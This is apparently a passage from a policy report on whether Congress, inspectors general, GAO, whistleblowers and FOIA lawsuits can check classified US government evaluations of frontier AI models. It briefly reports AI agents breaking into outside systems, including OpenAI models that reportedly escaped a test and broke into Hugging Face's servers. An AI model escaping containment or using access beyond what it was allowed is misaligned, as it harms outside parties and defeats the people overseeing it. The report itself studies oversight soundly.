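These sessions were limited as a check on the testers because the developer chose what to present. A demonstration can convince members that a model is powerful, but they can't learn from it how often the model fails, how it compares with its rivals, or what government evaluators concluded. The nearest thing to a report from the government's side was a briefing on Mythos by General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director. Senator Mark Warner, the Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, said that Rudd had briefed him and Cotton, two of Congress's 535 members, but he gave no details.

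In his June 26 letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again, Senator Budd cited a newspaper article as his source for the halt. He sits on the Intelligence Committee and may have known more, but he could not have put classified information in a public letter. He addressed it to two White House officials and sent copies to three cabinet secretaries, the White House chief of staff and the NSA's director, which gives some idea of how many people share responsibility for AI testing. He set no deadline and did not ask to see any findings, and the halt continued.

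Another Republican, Senator Jim Banks, wrote to the administration in early June about what the tests should cover. He wanted agencies to consider the possibility that AI becomes able to improve itself without human help, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Banks could make that request without seeing any test results, but a member who wants to judge whether a test was good needs access to the test itself.

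Pressure on Congress to do more rose in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning and companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. A bipartisan group of representatives urged House leaders to respond to these "warning shots", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI critic Gary Marcus linked to The Hill's report on a bipartisan push over government testing and complained that almost nobody knew what the government's voluntary framework contained. These efforts produced no law that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to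 fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), while the White House preferred a voluntary accord with the companies.

### Reports that the law requires

Congress would not need to know what to ask for if a law required agencies to report on their tests by a fixed date. Section 704 of the Senate's intelligence bill comes close to this, but it would not require the NSA to send anything to Congress. The NSA's AI centre would let outside researchers test unreleased models in a secure setting, with the developers' consent. The NSA would have to pass on security guidance to developers, and could restrict what the researchers published only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

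Section 705 would give the intelligence committees a classified report every six months on new uses of AI that the agencies were considering, including any tests they had run. Because the report would cover the agencies' own use of AI, it would omit a dangerous model that none of them planned to use. Section 710 would require a report on how the government handles security flaws in AI systems, and a briefing on how many software flaws AI is finding. The committee approved these sections two weeks before EO 14409, so it could not have written them with the new process in mind. The committee's unclassified report, issued in August, adds no requirement to report the results.

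The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version of the bill in a closed meeting in July. The bill would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies and significantly increase spending on their access to frontier models, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), but the public text doesn't include the amount.

Laws already in force have similar limits. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* reproduces a provision requiring the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI models in proportion to risk. The provision applies only to the intelligence community, so it does not bind CAISI.

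Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) write in *The NDAA* that the 2026 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1 and to send Congress the committee's report by January 31, 2027. At the end of June, no public document showed whether the committee existed. The act also requires the Pentagon to assess the major AI systems it uses, but not until January 2028, and it exempts systems with fewer than 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

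One clause of that act would be a good model for AI evaluations. When the Pentagon waives its policy on autonomous weapons, it must notify the defense committees in writing within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and include the reason for the waiver, its expected length and a description of the weapon, with any classified details in a separate annex. A similar notice after each classified AI test could name the model, the testers and the dates, so that members would know which classified report to request.

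The 2027 defense act could have required reports on tests of unreleased American models. Basumallik and colleagues do not mention such reports among the subjects of the drafts, though they list autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October the Senate's text was still the one from its Armed Services Committee, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) compares with the House's.

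Other bills would change who does the testing. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A broader House draft would give the centre $300 million over three years, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is ten times its present budget. The draft would also override state AI laws, which turned many safety advocates against it. A bill sponsored by Hawley and Blumenthal would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department and require developers to submit information to it, according to FedScoop. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed independent audits and transparency reports for large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits would give Congress a second source of evidence,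 independent of the executive branch.

### Subpoenas, money and confirmations

A committee can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Enforcing one against an agency is slow, because the president can claim executive privilege and criminal enforcement depends on the Justice Department, which answers to him. When a House committee subpoenaed that department in 2011 over a failed operation against gun smuggling, the resulting lawsuit did not end until 2019.

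Congress can get information more easily from an AI developer than from the executive branch. A developer has no executive privilege, and courts have held that trade secrecy does not justify withholding information from a congressional committee. Anthropic could not hand over nuclear findings it never received, but a committee could ask for the "high-level metrics" it did receive and for its correspondence with the testers. If the government objected that this material was classified, the committee would at least learn of that claim.

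The majority party normally controls subpoenas. According to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026), Democrats will take over the majority in January 2027, so new committee chairs will decide whether to issue subpoenas.

Congress can withhold money until an agency produces what Congress has asked for. The 2026 defense act froze a quarter of the travel budget of the defense secretary's office until the Pentagon delivered, among other things, unedited video of military strikes on boats. Congress could easily write a similar condition for the NSA. For CAISI it might backfire, because cutting its $10 million budget would hurt the testers but not the White House officials who stopped the reports. Congress also has to know where the money goes. According to the House intelligence bill, the agencies' budget documents do not explain a "significant"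 amount of intelligence spending.

The Senate's power over appointments works better against individuals. The Senate confirms the directors of the NSA and NIST, the head of the NNSA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, though not the head of CAISSI. One senator can delay a nominee to obtain a document. In April 2025 Wyden blocked the nominee to run CISA to make the agency release an unclassified report on weaknesses in American telephone networks. About three months later the agency promised to publish it. The tactic requires a vacancy at the right time and a senator who knows the document exists.

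### Reading the files

The best-known case of Congress checking secret briefings against the records behind them is the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after 2001. The CIA had briefed the committee on the programme, and its director, Michael Hayden, testified about it in April 2007. When the committee's staff later read the agency's cables, emails and memos, they found so many errors in his testimony that the study has an appendix comparing his statements with the records. The staff also counted at least 119 detainees, although the CIA had said it had held fewer than 100.

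Finding this out took a lot of work. The committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 to begin the investigation. The CIA made more than six million pages available on a separate computer network in a Virginia building it controlled, and paid contractors to read the documents before the committee's staff could. The CIA put the cost at about $40 million. A small team worked through the material for more than three years and wrote a classified report of over 6,700 pages, which the committee approved in December 2012. After two more years of comments, redactions and argument, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, but the full report is still secret.

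Even so, access was incomplete. In 2010 the CIA removed from the network about 900 documents already given to the staff, and the White House held back more than 9,000 others. Republican staff withdrew in 2009. CIA employees later searched computers that the committee was using, and the agency's director apologised. The staff also interviewed nobody from the CIA, at first because of a criminal investigation. Critics at the agency and among the committee's Republicans thought the lack of interviews had led the staff to misread events. Their objection is reasonable when it concerns people's motives, but interviews would not change the number of detainees in the records.

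None of the contacts that the press reported in 2026 gave congressional staff this kind of access to an AI evaluation. Reviewing one evaluation would be a much smaller job. The file would contain the questions, the model's answers, the graders' marks, and a note of which version the testers used and with what safeguards. If the NSA and CAISI both opened their files, a few cleared aides who understood AI testing could probably review the material from a test like CAISI's week-long evaluation of Opus 4.6 in weeks.

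Speed would matter more than it did for the CIA study. Developers release new models many times a year, and an inquiry that took five years would finish long after people had stopped using the model it examined. A late inquiry could still establish whether the testers' briefings had matched their files, which would help members decide how far to trust future briefings.

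## What can inspectors general, auditors and whistleblowers check?

An inspector general works inside the agency that runs the tests, so an audit can start from the test records instead of a briefing about them. Congress created most of these posts through the Inspector General Act of 1978, to end the conflict of interest when a programme's managers supervise its auditors. The government had 70 statutory inspectors general in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026).

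Inspectors general, auditors and whistleblowers have more access to unclassified AI tests than to classified ones. In four of the five departments that take part in AI testing, the secretary can stop an audit or withhold files from it on national security grounds. No inspector general covers the White House.

### Powers and reports

The U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, which contains the current text of the Inspector General Act, gives an inspector general timely access to all records available to the agency that relate to its programmes. Another law can restrict this access only if it expressly mentions the inspector general. An agency therefore can't refuse access just because a record is marked "Top Secret", although the audit staff need clearances. Inspectors general choose what to investigate. They can also hire outside experts, which would help because few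 auditors could judge a model's attempt at a hacking exercise.

Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from people and companies outside the government. If the Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed CAISI's test of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the office could demand Anthropic's record of which version it had supplied. But the general subpoena power doesn't cover testimony. This limit could matter at CAISI, where one director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The Commerce inspector general could read their official emails but could not make them answer questions. The Defense Department's inspector general, however, can compel testimony from people outside the government after giving the attorney general seven days' notice.

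An inspector general can run a full audit of a programme, a narrower inspection or evaluation, or an investigation of someone's conduct. Audits have stricter rules on evidence and documentation. For a test that lasted a week, an evaluation would probably be better, because it could finish while people were still using the model.

An auditor of AI tests could take a sample of finished evaluations and compare each summary with the logs. The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, made a similar check of secret surveillance requests. In a public report of December 2019, he compared the FBI's applications to monitor a former Trump campaign adviser with the files behind them, and found 17 significant errors and omissions. His office then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the supporting file for four of them, and the auditors found apparent errors in all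 the other 25. The Justice Department later judged nearly all of those errors minor.

Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service say that inspectors general spend too much effort on whether an agency followed its procedures and too little on whether the programme worked. In AI testing, an inspector general who looked only at procedures could confirm that the testers ran every planned exercise without checking whether those exercises could have detected a dangerous model.

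Inspectors general report to both the agency head and Congress. Twice a year they summarise their work, and the agency head must pass the summary to the relevant committees unaltered within 30 days. If they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the head must forward their report to Congress within seven days. They must also post each audit or evaluation online within three days of submitting it, but the U.S. Code does not authorise them to publish secrets. An audit of a classified test would therefore normally produce a classified report for the committees and a shorter public version. The agency under review usually has a say in which passages are secret.

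### Who covers which tester

The table shows which inspector general covers each office involved in AI testing, and what the law allows a secretary to block.

| Office | Inspector general | What a secretary can block | What Congress receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Commerce | No special power | – |
| NNSA | Energy | Access to Restricted Data, nuclear safeguards information and intelligence | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days of the secretary's notice |
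| NSA | The NSA's own | Any audit or access to information | The defense secretary's reasons within 7 days |
| NSA | Defense | Audits that need intelligence or other sensitive information | A statement from the inspector general within 30 days, then the secretary's reasons within another 30 |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Audits that need intelligence or other sensitive information | The secretary's reasons and the inspector general's response, within 30 days of the secretary's notice |
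| Treasury | Treasury | The same, and audits that need policy deliberations which could move markets | The secretary's reasons, within 30 days of the notice |
| National Cyber Director; Office of Science and Technology Policy | None | – | – |

The energy secretary could close most of the file on a model's nuclear evaluation to the inspector general, since much of it is probably Restricted Data. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary must first decide that this is necessary to protect national security. Even then, the inspector general could check unclassified details, such as when the NNSA tested the model, what the work cost, and whether anyone sent the results to the developer before release.

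The U.S. Code allows the defense secretary to stop the NSA's inspector general when "vital national security interests" require it. The provision still names the NSA, although it is in a section about smaller agencies, a group that the NSA's inspector general left in 2014. Another section gives the secretary a separate power over the Defense Department's inspector general, so moving the audit from one office to the other would not prevent the secretary from blocking it.

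Congress must be notified when a secretary uses one of these powers. Suppose the NSA's inspector general asks why a model fell below the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the defense secretary stops the inquiry. The intelligence and armed services committees should receive a statement of the reasons within a week, so they would know which test to ask about. But the statement may be classified, and the House Science Committee, which oversees CAISI, is not among the committees that must receive it.

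An agency can also delay without formally blocking anything, and delay alone doesn't trigger these notices. An inspector general who thinks the agency has unreasonably refused a request must report that to the agency head, who may be responsible for the delay.

Inspectors general, like congressional committees, have trouble overseeing the testing of one model by several agencies. The Commerce inspector general can demand CAISI's records but can only request the NSA's, because inspectors general may not subpoena federal agencies. Congress has sometimes solved this problem by creating a temporary special inspector general for a subject. The one for Afghanistan's reconstruction could trace spending through every agency involved, while the Defense Department's inspector general could examine only the military's part. No special inspector general was operating in July 2026. Congress could create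 one for AI testing or ask the existing offices for a joint review.

### The missing inspector general at the White House

The National Cyber Director and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy belong to the Executive Office of the President, which has no inspector general. The U.S. Code leaves the Executive Office out of the list of agencies that must have one. It also exempts the Executive Office from the annual report in which other federal bodies without an inspector general must explain how they audit themselves. In the 1990s, a House committee approved a bill, U.S. Congress' *Presidential and Executive Office Accountability Act*, with a section to create an inspector general for the Executive Office.

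CAISI's move towards the White House therefore limits what auditors can check. As long as the centre stays in the Commerce Department, that department's inspector general can read its files, including messages from the White House. The inspector general could establish when the instruction to stop publishing arrived in June, what it covered, and whether anyone at CAISI objected. But the inspector general cannot read records that exist only at the White House, which may explain why officials gave the instruction. If three senior officials move there, as planned, the inspector general will also be unable to read the notes they write there.

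### The Government Accountability Office

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, can work across departments, so in principle it could trace one model's evaluations from CAISI to the NSA and the NNSA.

Much of GAO's recent AI work concerns the government's own use of AI. In July 2025, for example, GAO reported that uses of generative AI at selected agencies had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. That review did not examine whether government testers could detect a dangerous model. An audit of a classified test might not be announced, so the absence of a public report is weak evidence that no audit has taken place.

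GAO's right to audit intelligence agencies is in dispute. The Justice Department advised in 1988 that GAO had no authority to review intelligence activities, because Congress had given that job to the intelligence committees. GAO disagreed. A 2010 law required the Director of National Intelligence to write rules on GAO's access. In 2011 the Director issued a directive telling agencies to cooperate in general, but normally to refuse information for reviews of "core" intelligence work, including collecting and analysing intelligence. GAO can sue most agencies for records, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

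An AI hacking benchmark is not obviously core intelligence work. If the NSA argued that its tests protect government networks, and so fall outside the duty to inform the intelligence committees, it would have a harder time telling GAO that they are core intelligence work. Congress would still have to ask for the audit. In 2008, GAO's head, David Walker, told a Senate subcommittee that GAO had space at the NSA but did not use it because it was getting no requests for work there.

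The White House has often not cooperated with GAO. In 2002, a federal judge dismissed GAO's lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. During the first Trump administration, GAO asked the White House Counsel's Office for information for five audits and received none, according to Government Executive's *White House Declines to Help GAO Review Appointee Ethics Disclosures* (2019).

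GAO's *DOGE* (2026) describes a similar experience with the Department of Government Efficiency, the group that President Trump set up to cut federal spending and staff. The Executive Office of the President answered some questions but provided none of the requested documents and did not respond to interview requests. Of the 25 other agencies that GAO asked, 10 had not provided the information by late July 2026. GAO still identified 206 people who had worked for the group from inside the Executive Office, partly through court filings. The audit took 17 months. Auditors of a classified AI test would have fewer public records to use, and if they took as long, the developer might have replaced the model several times before they finished.

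### Independence since January 2025

President Trump dismissed several inspectors general on January 24, 2025. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removed early in his second term. Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, was one of them. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the dismissal emails were identical and gave "changing priorities" as the reason. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive explanation before removing an inspector general.

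Several of the dismissed inspectors general sued. In September 2025, a federal judge agreed that the removals were improper but did not order the government to reinstate them, because the president could give the notice and remove them again. The 30-day rule gives Congress time to object and a stated reason to examine, but it gives inspectors general little job security, which they have to consider if they want to investigate a test that the White House would rather keep quiet.

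Most of the posts stayed empty for more than eight months, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a think tank. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described vacancies as persistently high. An acting inspector general has the same legal powers as a confirmed one and normally comes from the staff of an inspector general's office. Some career officials think acting inspectors general are therefore just as independent. Others point out that an acting official who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who decide who gets it. Both arguments are plausible, but the second seems stronger when the president has recently dismissed so many people at once.

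Some offices also now have political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, a marked break with past practice. An early analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service found that some offices published far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal year 2026 than in the past, as their staffs shrank. An office with fewer people is less likely to take on a new and technical subject such as AI testing, though none of this proves that anyone dropped a review of it.

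The White House budget office also withheld money from the inspectors general's joint council in autumn 2025, which shut the council down for more than a month. The public website that collects inspectors general's reports went offline, along with several offices' own sites and some of the web pages where people report wrongdoing.

### Raising a classified concern

Suppose an NSA analyst believes the agency told Congress that a model could not write working attack software, when the test logs show that it did. The analyst can't lawfully give the logs to a newspaper, but the U.S. Code provides a way to report an "urgent concern" to the congressional intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include a serious problem in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress about such an activity, and a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern.

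The analyst writes to the inspector general of the NSA, the Defense Department or the intelligence community as a whole. If the analyst confirms on March 1 that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has until March 14 to decide whether the complaint appears credible. A credible complaint goes to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees, with comments, so the committees should receive it by March 21. Those three weeks would use up most of the 30 days the government can have with a model before trusted partners get it.

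If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the analyst may go to the committees directly, but must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow the head's instructions on how to contact the committees securely. The head of the agency under suspicion therefore learns of the complaint before Congress does. The analyst can't ask a court to review how officials handled the complaint.

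In 2019, the intelligence community's inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what counts as an urgent concern. Employees may also tell members of the intelligence committees, or their staff, that they have filed a complaint and when, so members can ask what happened to it. But under title 50 of the U.S. Code (2021), the Director of National Intelligence can still stop the inspector general's investigations to protect vital national security interests.

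The bigger limitation for AI testing is that the procedure covers only intelligence activities. An NSA employee may have a good case for using it, but a scientist at CAISSI or the NNSA probably doesn't qualify unless an intelligence agency has borrowed that person for the test. The procedure also excludes differences of opinion about policy, which might rule out an analyst's complaint that the threshold for covered models is too high.

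Staff outside the intelligence agencies can still complain to their own department's inspector general, who must normally protect their identity. Whistleblower law also protects them if they tell Congress about serious wrongdoing or danger. The protection extends to classified information only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. It could therefore cover some of the Energy Department's findings, but not a benchmark that the NSA has classified.

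Federal law forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who make lawful disclosures. But NSA staff cannot appeal to the board that hears other civil servants' whistleblower cases, so they depend more on inspectors general to enforce the ban.

### Protection for developers' staff

Employees of an AI company may know about a withheld finding because the government shared it or because they ran a similar test themselves. If their company is a contractor for an intelligence agency, they can use the urgent concern procedure to report a problem with an intelligence activity. A December 2024 amendment to the U.S. Code covers a wider group. It allows "an individual", even one without a clearance, to give classified information to an intelligence agency's inspector general if they follow the security rules. For example, an engineer whose model unexpectedly produced nuclear weapons information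 could lawfully take it to one of these inspectors general.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has forbidden developers of frontier models to punish certain employees who disclose unclassified company information about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. They can also report violations of SB 53, including breaches of its disclosure duties.

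SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover a salesperson who sees an alarming test result or an outside contractor who helped run the test. It also does not protect someone who gives the result to a reporter, and a state law cannot authorise anyone to disclose federal secrets.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more subjects. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about AI security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The last category matters because releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. People who suffered reprisals could complain to the Labor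 Department, and go to court if the department took too long. They could win back their jobs and receive double back pay. Companies could not make staff waive these rights in employment contracts.

If Anthropic received worrying unclassified results from the NNSA and released the model anyway, an employee could tell a congressional committee under the bill. The committee would then have a reason to ask the company and the agency for the file.

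## Can the public get the records through the courts?

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, without a clearance, a seat on a committee or a reason, and can sue if the agency refuses. In August 2026 the nonprofit group Protect Democracy requested the government's voluntary framework on AI testing under the Act. Within three months its lawsuit had produced 132 almost blank pages and a list of 30 records that the government withheld. The list discloses several facts that the White House had not announced, but nothing from the framework except its title.

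### How the Act works

FOIA covers federal agencies, but not Congress, the courts or the president's closest aides. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) count as agencies, so FOIA gives the public a legal claim to files that no inspector general can demand.

An agency has 20 business days to answer a request. It must process a request ahead of others if the requester shows an urgent need to inform the public, and it has ten calendar days to decide whether the requester has shown one. Agencies often miss these deadlines. They received a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, and the backlog has never been larger, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*.

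The agency must release what it finds unless one of nine exemptions applies. Four of them matter here:

- **Exemption 1** covers records that an executive order allows officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign policy, but only if they are "in fact properly classified".
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute tells agencies to withhold.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets, and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from somebody else, such as a company.
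- **Exemption 5** covers letters and memos within the government that it could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussion before a decision.

An exemption protects information rather than whole documents, so the agency must release any part it can reasonably separate from the exempt text. If two paragraphs of a seven-page document describe a secret test, the agency should black them out and release the rest. Since 2016, an agency has also been allowed to withhold exempt information only if it foresees some actual harm from disclosure or a law forbids disclosure.

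In court, the requester has to argue about documents that only the other side has read. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had this problem when he sued for the government's evaluations of how agencies managed their staff. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington required the government to list what it was withholding and give a reason for each part. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. The judge can also read the documents privately and order the agency to release them.

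### The request and the lawsuit

On August 7, four days after the White House announced that the framework was final, Protect Democracy sent its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The group asked for the framework's text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it, and for the same kinds of information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share and fix software flaws.

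ONCD answered on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". It had 144 overdue requests in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Quarterly FOIA Report* (2026), but it had processed 110 requests that quarter and received only 13. The Treasury and the export control bureau did not reply within ten days, and OSTP asked Protect Democracy to send the request again by another route.

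Protect Democracy sued the four agencies on September 1 in the federal district court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that the executive branch has built a "secret de facto regulatory regime" whose rules a few companies have read but Congress has not. It does not ask for the classified benchmarks or the threshold. It contrasts the government's silence with the response to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two outside groups published their own analysis, based on roughly 1,300 transcripts of the AI agents' actions.

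The complaint is less persuasive where it treats the framework and the June order against Anthropic as parts of one regime. The order used export control powers, so the framework's text might not explain it.

Protect Democracy also asked the judge to order the agencies to finish their searches by September 15, and to release the records or justify withholding them by September 30. Some legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on were due to expire on September 30, and Congress had to decide whether to extend them. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) concedes that courts seldom grant such orders in FOIA cases, but courts have granted them when records would soon lose their value. In 2006, for instance, a judge set a deadline for records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on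 the wiretapping. Such an order makes an agency work faster, but the agency can still claim any exemption.

Several people filed declarations in support, including California state senator Josh Becker. In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, Becker (2026) describes a state bill that would create voluntary AI safety standards and says the legislature had published every version of it. He says he and his colleagues could not decide whether to follow or depart from the federal framework because they were not allowed to read it. They also faced possible claims that federal policy overrides state AI laws. Becker took no position on whether the federal policy was good.

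### Blank pages, then an index

OSTP replied first, with 132 pages. In mid-September, Protect Democracy gave them to Marcus, who found almost everything redacted. The pages did show that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms AI companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

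ONCD refused the request on behalf of all four agencies in a letter of October 30. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, stating that they could not reasonably separate anything for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it, which Protect Democracy posted online.

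| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The framework's date in the index supports the White House's statement that it met the August 1 deadline. The messages to AI labs, all emails except one Commerce Department letter, name partners whom the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. They begin five weeks before the framework's date, so officials were choosing partners before the rules for choosing them were final. This fits the events of late June, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 returned for a limited group of organisations and OpenAI restricted its new models to partners the government had vetted.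 The index doesn't name the labs or the models, and several messages may concern the same model, so the number of tests can't be inferred from the 28 messages.

The entry on legal authority is more surprising because the government identified only the draft order, written nine days before President Trump signed the final version. According to the index, the draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, about authorities. If the search was thorough, the four agencies had no separate document setting out the legal basis for the framework. That is not necessarily improper, since an agency may not need a special statute to ask companies for voluntary help. It would matter much more if the framework turned out not to be voluntary in practice.

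Protect Democracy had asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms, but the index lists no record described that way. The terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them. A requester can challenge an inadequate search in court, and a gap like this is a reason to consider doing so.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions by November 6.

### Do the exemptions fit?

The government's weakest argument for withholding the framework is probably Exemption 3. That argument relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects descriptions of cyber threats, and of defences against them, that companies share with the government. A company's warning about a flaw in its software would qualify. But the framework is a set of rules for early access to AI models, and officials wrote it themselves. If a passage draws on information that companies shared under the Act, officials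 could remove that passage. A list of trusted partners doesn't look like a description of a threat or a defence either.

Exemption 5 fits the draft order well, since the draft came before the decision and apparently contains legal advice, but it fits the framework badly. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that the protection for internal discussion does not extend to the policy an agency finally adopts, and in 2021 that the test is whether the agency treats a document as its final view. The White House announced that the framework was final. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reports that officials have also defended the secrecy by saying the framework is still evolving. However, a policy can be final even if officials can still amend it.

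The letter also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which can protect even final documents. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed his own request for the framework and told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege. That is slightly overstated, because the privilege can cover an agency's copy of confidential advice to the president. But it is hard to describe rules that officials went over with AI companies as confidential advice. In 2013 a federal judge in Washington criticised what she called "secret law" and rejected a similar claim for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that had circulated widely within the government.

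The government claimed Exemption 4, which protects confidential business information, for the messages about trusted partners but not for the framework itself. It argued that the names in the messages come from confidential customer lists submitted to ONCD. Customer lists are ordinary commercial secrets, so this is a reasonable argument for withholding at least some of the names. A claim for the framework would probably have failed, because the exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government.

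But a message clearing a partner also records a government decision. In 2010 the federal appeals court in New York refused to let the Federal Reserve use Exemption 4 to withhold the names of banks it had lent to, reasoning that the government does not obtain information about its own acts from outsiders. Judges in Washington don't have to follow that decision, and they might treat this case differently because the labs supplied the partners' names. Even so, customer confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold how many partners the government approved, how many it rejected or what criteria it used. Without any of this information, outsiders who obtained the framework could not tell whether officials were following it.

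### Exemption 1 and the judges

Exemption 1 is the government's strongest claim, mainly because judges usually defer to the agency. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against members of Congress who had sued for papers on an underground nuclear test, and held that judges could not review whether the papers were properly classified. Congress amended the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, to allow that review, but judges still give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn explanation. Courts in Washington, which hear most of these cases, normally accept an explanation if it is logical or plausible and nothing in the record contradicts it or suggests bad faith.

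Judges have sensible reasons for deferring to the government. They are not experts in intelligence, may not know how a harmless-looking fact fits with others an enemy already has, and cannot undo a mistaken release. But deference can also protect a false or careless claim. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a fatal bomber crash after the government said that releasing it would expose secret equipment. The justices did not read the report. When it became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the equipment. Although that was not a FOIA case, judges in FOIA cases rely on the same kind of assurance from the government.

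Requesters do best when they can use the government's own words. In August 2026, in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Defense Department, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. It still ruled against the government because officials' statements and actions at the time showed that they wanted to make an example of the company.

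Protect Democracy can cite such a remark. In early August an unnamed White House official told Axios that things being "unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Less than three months later, the government claimed that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been mistaken, or somebody may have classified the framework afterwards. Executive Order 13526 permits officials to classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document and with the personal involvement or direction of a senior official. The judge could therefore ask who classified the framework, and when. If it was already classified when White House staff went over it with companies on August 4, the companies' staff should have had clearances.

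The remark may not be enough, because courts usually require an official public disclosure before they hold that the government has given up a secret, and an anonymous comment to a reporter is weak evidence of one. Press leaks don't count as official disclosure. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework would limit company employees' access to a model during the government's review, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it, but the government can still argue that the framework's text is secret.

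### The case for withholding

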